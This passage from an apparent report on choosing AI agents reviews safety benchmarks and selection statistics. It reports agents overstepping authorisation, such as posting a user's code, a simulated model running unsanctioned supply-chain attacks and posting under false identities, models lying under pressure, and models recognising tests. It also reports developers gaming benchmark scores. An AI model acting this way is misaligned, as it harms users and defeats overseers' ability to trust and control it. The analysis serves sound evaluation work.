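Kearns fitted the statistical model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, from logic puzzles to sarcasm detection. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and it had the largest loading of any factor on 15 of the 19 sets. Larger models also scored higher on it, as they did on similar dominant factors in two earlier studies by other researchers. Kearns suspected that such a factor mostly reflects model size.

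He therefore built a version in which the factors depend on size directly:

*B* = *L*[*w* log *n*] + *E*

*B* holds the scores of all the models, *n* holds their sizes, and *w* is the strength of the link between size and each factor. The new statistical model also relates factors to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since a score on a multiple-choice test should not fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The S-shaped curve without the size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve probably caused most of the change. The new model's average error in predicting scores on unseen tasks was smaller than its main rival's (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant.

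These were all capability tests, so the thesis contains no estimate for honesty or judgement. It does give buyers a reason to be suspicious of long lists of scores, because a vendor who reports high marks for "integrity", "judgement" and "reasoning" may have measured one quality three times. The retailer cannot check this with five candidates, since the method needs scores from many models.

### Judging an action and taking one

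*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests a narrow but important part of judgement, knowing when to act and when to check with the user. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the model to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the paired scenario, the action deletes the thumbnail permanently.

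There are 48 such matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, and who will see the result. Ten models from five families answered every scenario five times.

Three computer-science students supplied the human answers, and they often disagreed. All three gave the same label to 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on another 70, and seven had no majority. Their chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 on the choice between acting and not acting, and 0.44 on the choice among all four responses. Any one student matched the other two on 74% to 80% of scenarios, while the best model matched the majority on 73%. This measure cannot detect whether a model has better judgement than the students, and Pochampally treats their labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

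The score can mislead even as a measure of agreement with the students. Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models reacted as intended in 22 to 34 of them. He wrote the rule as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so nobody would expect it to do as well on new ones. Still, a buyer with only the agreement scores would have preferred the rule to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 58.1%.

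Matched pairs are a good way to catch agents that succeed by reacting only to alarming words. *SudoBench*, a benchmark for agents, has 135 pairs in which the prompt stays identical and only the authorisation behind it changes, so such an agent will get one half of a pair wrong. However, the two halves must differ only in the factor being tested. In DelegationBench, 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's measured reaction to higher stakes from 41.7 percentage points to 12.0, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's to 100.

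The format of the question also mattered. Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to each model in five equivalent formats, including a reordered menu and an open question with no menu. How often Opus 4.8 chose to act changed by at most 4.2 points across formats, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, changed by 52.5 points. No format suited every model, but varying the order of the options helped most of them and takes almost no extra effort.

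The most important result for the retailer is that every model asked the user less often when it had to do the work than when it was judging. Pochampally tested this by turning the same 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, where the model had to build its own action and could ask the user a question at any time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in 4.2% of its tasks. It also had the highest agreement score, so a buyer who ranked candidates on that score would have chosen an agent that almost never checked with anyone.

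Nobody yet knows what caused the drop. In the tasks, the model did not see a proposed action, it answered in a different format and nothing reminded it that permission was an issue. Each model still acted more often in the scenarios it had earlier judged safe to act on (correlations of 0.41 to 0.75). But the comparison between models, which someone choosing among them needs, did not carry over from the judgements to the tasks.

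The gaps are also specific to ambiguous cases. In further tests where a written policy settled the answer, three of the models chose correctly 97% to 100% of the time, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from a set of retail tasks. These results are encouraging for a refund desk, where written rules can cover much of the work, but they are evidence of rule-following rather than judgement.

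### Conduct under ordinary pressure

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded only what agents did and asked them no questions. They developed their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which a real agent went beyond what its user had authorised. For each case they wrote down the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the specific actions the instruction did not authorise. In one case, a user wants a programming error diagnosed and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

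The cases were expanded into 286 tasks in which the forbidden actions were still technically possible, so the agent had to choose not to take them. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), attempted every task once. A run counted as overstepping if the agent took at least one forbidden action.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best of the 24 combinations to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). The harness affected the rate for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, which is another reason to test the complete agent and not the model alone.

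Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they received a malicious message meant to mislead them (17.6%), so the retailer will miss much of the problem if it tests only for resistance to attack. Agents also overstepped about as often when the action caused no direct harm as when it did. A test that counts only damage would pass an agent that deletes a customer's old complaints without being asked, as long as nobody needed them.

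Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and subject area, but agents may have asked more often on tasks where the boundary was easy to see.

The study's design does not support the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and most put some pressure on the agent to do so again, so the average rate for everyday errands could be much lower. The measured rate could also be too low for these tasks, because the scoring covers only listed actions and ignores other unauthorized ones. The comparison between agents is more useful than the rate, but it is narrow because it covers only four models and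 tasks limited to five minutes.

AuthorizationBench and DelegationBench also rank GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 in opposite orders. In DelegationBench, when judging actions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the scenarios where the students would have held back, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. In AuthorizationBench, under ordinary pressure, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.4% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 25.1%. Two models are too few to settle anything, and the settings differed, but these results are some evidence that the two benchmarks don't measure the same thing.

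### An attack that nobody requested

Some overstepping is far more serious than an unwanted forum post. On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from simulations, involving no live systems, in which agents carried out a security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5.

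GPT-6 Astra's higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it was more willing to break the rules, because completing an attack also takes skill. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra, such as posting under false identities to dispute accurate security reviews.

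GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked overstepped less, but in this test the model that asked overstepped the most. A selector who counts questions therefore also needs to look at what the agent does with a vague answer, including the routine "use your discretion" that a busy clerk might send.

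AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. DelegationBench found near-perfect rule-following in short decisions by other models, but this evidently can't be assumed for long tasks with a difficult goal.

The figures describe the model with its cyber classifiers (filters designed to block such activity) switched off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections in the released product. The 29.2% figure is therefore better evidence of what might happen if the safeguards failed. It does not estimate what the released agent would do, because a buyer gets the model and the safeguards together. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation. The figures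 do not cover the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

An agent that tells a customer something false may be lying or may be wrong, and many older tests of truthfulness scored both the same way. *The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), separates them by comparing two statements from the model. The model makes the first under pressure, for example when the instructions give it a role in which the truth is inconvenient. It makes the second in reply to neutral questions in a separate conversation, which the testers repeat to check whether the answer is stable. They treat a stable answer as the model's belief. The benchmark counts a pressured statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and measures accuracy by whether the belief matches the facts.

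Suppose a customer is due some money because a parcel arrived late, and the refund agent has a target for keeping refunds down.

| Answer to a neutral question | Statement to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel was late | It was late | Honest and accurate |
| The parcel was late | It was on time | A lie |
| The parcel was on time | It was on time | An honest mistake |
| The parcel was on time | It was late | A lie that happens to be true |

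A test that only compares the statement with the facts would score the second and third rows as the same failure. They need different remedies, because better access to courier data would fix the mistake but not the lie.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many leading models that scored well on truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure. Developers have since replaced those models, so the 2025 scores are of little use for choosing an agent now, but the method is still useful.

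The test's weak point is its measure of belief, because a neutral answer is itself behaviour. The model may also be playing a role its instructions gave it, which some people would call obedience to the operator rather than dishonesty. For a retailer, this objection matters less than it might seem, because the customer receives the same false statement either way. But it does affect the diagnosis, because the danger from an agent that lies only on instruction depends on whether its employer is honest.

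Other tests don't need to establish what an AI system believes, because they use a fact that is hardly in doubt. AISI's RealityTest checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The retailer can similarly compare an agent's reports with its logs, without working out what the agent believed about the parcel. A faulty summary could still produce the same false report, so repeated false reports that favour the agent's target would be stronger evidence of dishonesty than a single one.

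### Questionnaires about character

Asking a model about its own character costs almost nothing, so it would be convenient if its answers predicted its conduct even as well as integrity tests predict the conduct of job applicants.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to standard personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. The answers did not reliably predict behaviour, and where the two were related, the pattern often differed from the one found in humans. Instructing a model to adopt a certain personality changed its answers in the expected direction but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

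That last result is a particular problem for anyone using questionnaires to choose an agent, because a developer could improve an agent's answers by adding a line about valuing honesty to its instructions, without changing how it handles refunds. Job applicants fake answers too, but they have at least some memory of how careful they have been. A model's description of itself may depend more on its training text and instructions than on any record of its conduct.

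The correlations within each model in DelegationBench suggest that answers about particular actions are somewhat more informative. But these answers too can differ from what an agent does. Pochampally cites work in which agents recognised a command as dangerous when asked directly and still ran it during a task. In another study he cites, models that refused a harmful request in text did not always refuse to carry it out with tools.

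### Whether the scores track capability

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, it adds no information beyond capability tests for someone choosing between agents. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined many models' results on capability benchmarks into one score and correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Several safety benchmarks followed capability closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. They worried that a developer could present routine gains in capability as progress on safety. Other benchmarks, including some on bias and flattery, had weak or negative correlations with capability.

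More capable models have mostly not done better on tests that put them under pressure or observe their conduct. Honesty in MASK did not improve with scale. In AuthorizationBench, how often an agent finished tasks was unrelated to how often it overstepped, across the 24 combinations. In DelegationBench, the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most, while GPT-5.6 Sol came eighth of ten. In AISI's simulation, the more capable model behaved worse.

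The finding from AuthorizationBench is weaker than it looks. Three of the four models finished about 95% of the tasks, and this narrow range of scores may be hiding a link. The 24 combinations also come from only four models. A larger set that included much weaker agents might produce a different result.

A test's scores can have a low correlation with capability by accident, as random numbers would. Anyone choosing between agents also needs different tests of the same trait to agree, and the conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that current tests do not yet do so.

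### What a selector may infer

The retailer can draw different conclusions from each kind of test, and some of them depend on whether the result was good or bad.

| Test | What a good result supports | What a bad result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a described action | The model can recognise some requests that need approval, at least in that format | Send doubtful cases to the clerk by rule |
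| Short decisions under a written policy | Similar refunds can run under written rules | Do not rely on instructions alone |
| Tasks with ordinary pressure | This agent is a better bet than its rivals for similar tasks | Block the actions it took without authority |
| Simulated serious misconduct | Little, unless the agent had the skill to misbehave | It can happen, so the agent needs outside safeguards |
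| Honesty under pressure | The agent kept to its stated belief under those pressures | Check its reports against the log |
| Questionnaire about character | Almost nothing about conduct | Almost nothing about conduct |

Bad results are generally stronger evidence than good ones. One completed attack shows that an agent can carry out such an attack under those conditions, but a hundred clean runs do not show what it would do in other conditions. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

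The largest gap in the evidence is whether test scores predict how agents behave in real work. Neither DelegationBench nor AuthorizationBench followed its agents into real work to see whether the low scorers caused more trouble. AuthorizationBench comes closest because its tasks grew out of real failures, but this supports the test's content, not its predictive power. A retailer could supply some of the missing evidence by running two or three candidates on the same test tickets, letting each draft refunds for a clerk, and comparing the test scores with the false reports in the logs.

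## What follows from choosing on an imperfect score

If the retailer tests several agents, it will probably pick the one with the best score. Even if the test is fair and nobody has tried to game it, the winner will usually have scored higher than it deserves, some unsuitable agents will pass, and a clean record won't rule out rare failures. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it, can make all of this worse. Simple formulas give the rough size of each of these three effects.

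### High scores shrink

Put test scores and later outcomes on the same kind of scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a straight line describes the relationship between them, then for a candidate with score *x*:

expected outcome = *r* × *x*

Here *r* is the validity coefficient, which averages 0.31 for integrity tests as predictors of job performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of candidates average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their expected job performance is 0.31 × 1.75, or about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens because a very high score usually comes partly from the quality that matters and partly from things that don't help in the job, such as luck or a knack for tests. The formula also works for a trait if *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, although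 nobody can observe that correlation directly.

A gain of 0.54 from the best tenth of candidates may seem hardly worth the cost of testing. Many psychologists in the 1930s took a similarly gloomy view, because they rated tests by how much they reduced the error in predicting each person's result. By that standard, a test with an *r* of 0.50 is only 13% as good as a perfect one, and a test with an *r* of 0.31 is about 5% as good. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, objected that an employer mainly wants more good people among those it hires. They therefore calculated:

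share suitable among those selected = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the number of selected candidates who are suitable, and *B* is the number who are not. Both depend on *r*, on how many candidates are suitable to begin with, and on how many the employer selects. These are some of their results for an *r* of 0.30:

| Suitable among all candidates | Among the top tenth | Among the top fifth | Among the top half |
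|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| 20% | 37% | 33% | 27% |
| 10% | 22% | 19% | 14% |

If half of all candidates are suitable, about 71% of the top-scoring tenth are suitable. (The figure is almost the same at an *r* of 0.31.) This weak test is a substantial improvement on picking at random, but about 29% of the selected candidates are still unsuitable. If only one candidate in ten is suitable, most of the top-scoring tenth are unsuitable.

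The gain also depends on being able to reject most candidates. A large employer can take the top tenth, while a retailer comparing five agents can at best take one in five. The 67% in the table is slightly too high for the retailer because Taylor and Russell assumed a large pool. The best of five candidates is on average less exceptional than the top fifth of thousands, and has about a 64% chance of being suitable.

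### The best of several noisy scores

Choosing the highest score creates a bias even if every score is unbiased by itself. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. It is easiest to see when the candidates are all equally good, since the highest score then belongs to whichever one was luckiest. In that case:

expected overstatement = *σ* × *m*

*σ* is the standard deviation of the error in each score, and *m* is the average of the highest value when one number per candidate is drawn at random from a standard bell curve. *m* is 0.85 for three candidates, 1.16 for five and, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for thirty.

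If the retailer gives 250 test tickets to each of five agents, and each agent's true rate of false reports is 4%, the error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 250), or 1.24 percentage points. On average, the agent with the best score will have a measured rate of 2.6%, about 1.4 points better than its true rate. The retailer would think this agent made false reports about a third less often than the average agent, even though all five have the same true rate.

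Real candidates differ in true value, which reduces the bias, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in their simulation. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the expected overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as in the original paper. The option with the highest estimate is still the best one 73% of the time, so choosing it is sensible, but on average it performs worse than its score.

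Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards what the chooser expected before the test. In its simplest form:

revised estimate = prior + *w* × (score − prior), where *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The prior is the average the chooser expected, and *τ* is how much true values vary between candidates. Suppose the retailer expects agents to average 4% false reports, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Agent A files 7 false reports on 250 tickets (2.8%), and agent B files 1 on 50 (2.0%). B's result is much noisier, so it moves further towards the prior, and the revised estimates are 3.5% for A and 3.8% for B. The retailer should prefer A despite its higher raw rate. If both had taken the same number of tickets, the revision would have raised both estimated rates without changing the ranking.

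The prior is the weak point, since the retailer invented the 4% and the 1 point. That may matter less than it seems. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a method of this type reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But they designed it for high-throughput use, and five agents provide little information about how much agents vary. A simpler option is to test the winner again on new tickets and use only the second score as the forecast, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

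### When few candidates are unsuitable

Many selectors use a test only to reject candidates. How much a pass or a failure reveals depends on the *base rate*, the share of unsuitable candidates in the group being tested. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of unsuitable candidates the test catches, and *f* the share of suitable candidates it wrongly fails.

share unsuitable among those that fail = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

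share unsuitable among those that pass = *b*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

An online marketplace might screen 1,000 agents, of which 20 are unsuitable, using a test that catches 80% of the unsuitable agents and wrongly fails 10% of the rest.

| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Pass the test | 4 | 882 | 886 |

Only 14% of the failed agents are unsuitable, even though the test is right about nine times in ten. The marketplace has still gained something, because the share of unsuitable agents drops from 2% among all the candidates to 0.45% among those that passed. The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

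| Unsuitable before the test | Unsuitable among those that fail | Unsuitable among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

Security services face a problem like the one in the top row. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies. The Council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the evidence supported and calculated the results for a sensitive threshold and a strict one.

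| Threshold | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 8 |

With the sensitive threshold, investigators have about 200 suspects for every spy they catch. The strict threshold flags very few loyal employees but misses most of the spies. The Council concluded that this choice was unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy, and it warned that too much confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

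Doctors handle the same problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Agents are easier to retest than people. If the marketplace gave its 114 failed agents a second test with the same error rates, and the errors on the two tests were independent, about 13 unsuitable agents and 10 suitable ones would fail again, so more than half of the agents that failed twice would be unsuitable. But about three unsuitable agents would pass the second time, and readmitting every agent that passed would raise the number of false passes from four to about seven. If the two tests tended to make the same mistakes, the retest would separate suitable from unsuitable agents less well.

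A buyer rarely knows the base rate of suitable agents, which also depends on the buyer's standard for suitability. Every agent in AuthorizationBench overstepped at least sometimes, so a buyer that treated any overstepping as disqualifying would have found no suitable candidate. No test can improve a selection from a pool with no suitable candidates.

### What a clean record rules out

Now take an agent that has made no serious mistake in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

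upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

After 250 clean trials, the upper bound on an agent's failure rate is 1.2%, because an agent that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. For a retailer with 10,000 refunds a month, the record is therefore compatible with up to about 120 failures a month. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Doctors use the same shortcut, the *rule of three*, which divides three by the number of clean trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

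The true rate will sometimes be above the bound. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) gives a small example. In one set of simulated tool-use tasks, a process that picked its steps at random had a known 1 in 70 chance of success, but it failed in all 256 independent trials, which had a probability of only 2.5%. The rule of three would have given a bound of about 1.2%, below the true rate of 1.4%. Error bars based on resampling the observed results didn't help either, because every resample contained only failures.

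The bound is also a poor best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had one. The rule of three gives an alarming bound of 1.8% for the new dye. Starting from the expectation that it would be about as risky as the old one, they put the average estimate at 0.022% and the 95% limit at 0.11%. The retailer could similarly start from the record of an agent's previous version, but cautiously, since a new version can be worse, as Opus 4.8 was at avoiding fraudulent wholesalers.

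A pessimistic bound can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill was 1.8% with the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% with the family's best estimate of that rate. A retailer that entered a pessimistic *f* in the base-rate formulas would likewise take a failed test too lightly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5% and can make comparisons between options incoherent.

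A clean record is weaker evidence when the failure being tested for is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, after 520 clean trials. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean record is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, and one observed failure would be stronger evidence than the whole clean record. A single failure and the clean record are equally strong evidence when the lower rate is about 0.13%, and the failure is stronger evidence at rates below that.

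All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the test cases match the mix of real work. If every test ticket is in English and a third of customers write in Spanish, the bound applies only to the English tickets. The simple formula also assumes that the tester didn't keep going until the result looked good. An agent that fails on 2% of tickets has a 0.6% chance of getting through the first 250 without a failure. But if the retailer restarts the count after every failure, it will eventually see 250 clean tickets in a row, even if the agent hasn't improved.

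Developers do want to restart after failures, because they fix what they find. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the chance that the next session contains a *kind* of failure that testers have not yet seen. It builds on a method that biologists use for undiscovered species. The simplest version divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 250 tickets, the chance that the next ticket shows a new kind would be about 2%. Li and colleagues add an upper bound that stays valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their bound was lower than simpler ones, which makes it more useful. It also assumes independent tasks, though they describe an extension for cases where the mix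 of test tasks differs from the mix in real use.

A clean record on single attempts is weaker evidence about an agent that can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten trials at each step. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

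### A handful of candidates

Most of these formulas need numbers that researchers on hiring can estimate from thousands of people. A buyer of agents may be choosing between five models, which is far too few to estimate *r*. If *k* independent models give a correlation of *r* between a test and later conduct, a standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is:

tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96 ÷ √(*k* − 3))

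(The functions tanh and artanh correct for the fact that correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1.) For an observed *r* of 0.31, the interval is:

| Models compared | 95% confidence interval for *r* |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.79 to 0.94 |
| 10 | −0.40 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

Five models are too few to tell whether the test is excellent, useless or misleading. Ruling out a correlation of zero would take about 41 models. That estimate is optimistic because models from the same developer share training methods and data, so ten models from three companies provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

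Giving each model more tickets doesn't solve this. Extra tickets make each agent's score more precise, but *r* depends on differences between models, and the retailer still has only five models. It can measure accurately how often each agent makes mistakes on the test and still not know whether the test predicts which agent will behave best in the job.

### Thousands of copies

A false pass also has different consequences when the candidate is software. Suppose 5% of the candidates that pass a test are unsuitable. A retailer that hires 1,000 clerks with this test should expect about 50 unsuitable ones. If it instead selects one agent and runs 1,000 copies, there is a 95% chance that none are unsuitable and a 5% chance that all are.

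| | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number unsuitable | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7 | 1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218 |
| Chance that all are unsuitable | Practically zero | 5% |

The averages are the same, so a retailer that could absorb any loss might not care about the difference. But most organisations can cope with 50 bad clerks out of 1,000 more easily than with a small chance that every refund goes through an agent that can't be trusted. If many retailers choose the same agent, they will also discover the problem at the same time.

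Copies are also weak checks on one another. If the retailer has one clerk review another's refunds, and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsuitable is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With two copies of one agent, it is still 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this mathematically with a hidden cause that makes either all attempts in a sequence succeed or all of them fail. Two steps that each succeed with probability *r* would both succeed with probability *r*² if they were independent, but with the shared cause the probability is *r*. (Their *r* is a success rate, not a correlation.) Even a precise measurement of the average success rate does not show whether the steps are independent or share a cause.

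The contrast is less extreme in practice. Copies handle different tickets and usually involve some randomness, so they don't all make the same mistake at the same moment. If an agent mishandles orders paid for with two cards, every copy will do so, but only on those orders. A shared fault is also easier to fix because one correction can reach every copy, whereas with 50 clerks someone first has to find out which ones need retraining.

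### Whether more trials make up for it

A good reply to the worry about copies is that, because they are the same, a trial of one is evidence about all of them, and the retailer can run far more trials than any person could complete. A clerk who handles 40 tickets a day would need about three years to get through 30,000, while a thousand copies would need to handle only 30 each. The retailer can also repeat the whole test when the developer releases an update, which would be impractical for a clerk returning from a training course.

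For mistakes that occur on ordinary tickets, this is an advantage over hiring. If an agent misreads one photograph in 2,000, 30,000 varied tickets will almost certainly reveal it. No job interview could detect such a low error rate in a person.

The number of trials can be misleading, however, if the retailer runs the same tickets repeatedly. Running 300 tickets 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but an agent that handles a ticket correctly once will tend to handle it correctly again. A standard correction for repeated measurements is:

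effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of runs per ticket, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same ticket. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 30,000 runs give about as much information as 600 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5% instead of 0.01%. The retailer would learn more by spending its money on new tickets than on more runs of the same tickets.

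Someone also has to check 30,000 results, which takes nearly as much work as the clerks' original job. The retailer could use another AI model as the judge, but if it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to about 1 in 5,000. Li and colleagues describe a way to combine an automated judge with a smaller number of reliable checks while keeping the statistical guarantee.

More trials help least with integrity. If only one ordinary ticket in 5,000 tempts the agent to lie, 30,000 tickets will include about six temptations. Six honest reports are compatible with an agent that lies up to 39% of the time when it has something to gain. The retailer can write thousands of tempting tickets, but then it has to know what real temptations look like, and the agent may notice that the tickets are artificial. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy for anything it recognises as a test,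 the results all depend on that one policy. Further trials, even with many more copies of the model, would then mostly measure how it behaves in tests.

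## Candidates that recognise the test or prepare for it

The retailer's test tickets are useful only if the agent handles them as it would handle tickets from real customers. Job applicants rehearse for hiring tests, and AI developers have a commercial reason to train their models for the benchmarks that buyers consult. Recent models can also often recognise a test without help.

### Three ways to ruin a measure

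Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can lose its value. One is regression to the mean, which can happen even if nobody responds to the measure. The paper calls the others extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Extremal* failure occurs when the best scores lie outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Suppose that among the retailer's past agents, those with fewer customer complaints made better decisions. An agent with no complaints may be paying every claim. In the simplest version, the true value is *M* + *x* for any score *M* up to some limit and *M* + *y* above it. A buyer who has only seen scores up to the limit knows *x* and will misjudge every candidate above it.

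The harm from selecting on a score also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a bell curve, selection does only mild damage. If very large errors are common enough (formally, if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation between score and goal can turn negative among the top scorers. If a few agents have found a way to get full marks without doing the work, their scores contain errors of this kind, and a retailer that picks the highest scorer will probably pick one of them.

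*Causal* failure occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and so changes what it shows. An agent that looked up an order has more to report, so a long report may be a sign of an honest one. If the retailer then demands long reports, every agent will write them, and their length will no longer show which agent checked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a similar example, in which selecting for length produces longer answers of the same quality. Managers can cause this failure by accident if they tell clerks to let small errors through, which raises the approval rate without improving the agent.

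*Adversarial* failure involves a second party that has its own aims and knows how the buyer will choose. For example, a developer might run 20 versions of an agent on the same 250 public tickets and advertise the best result. If each version files false reports on 4% of tickets, the advertised rate will average about 1.7%, for the same reason that the best of five agents looked better than it was. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe what happens when the buyer offers a reward, and name it after a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A retailer that promises its contract to whoever tops a public ranking offers a similar reward.

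### How far people can fake

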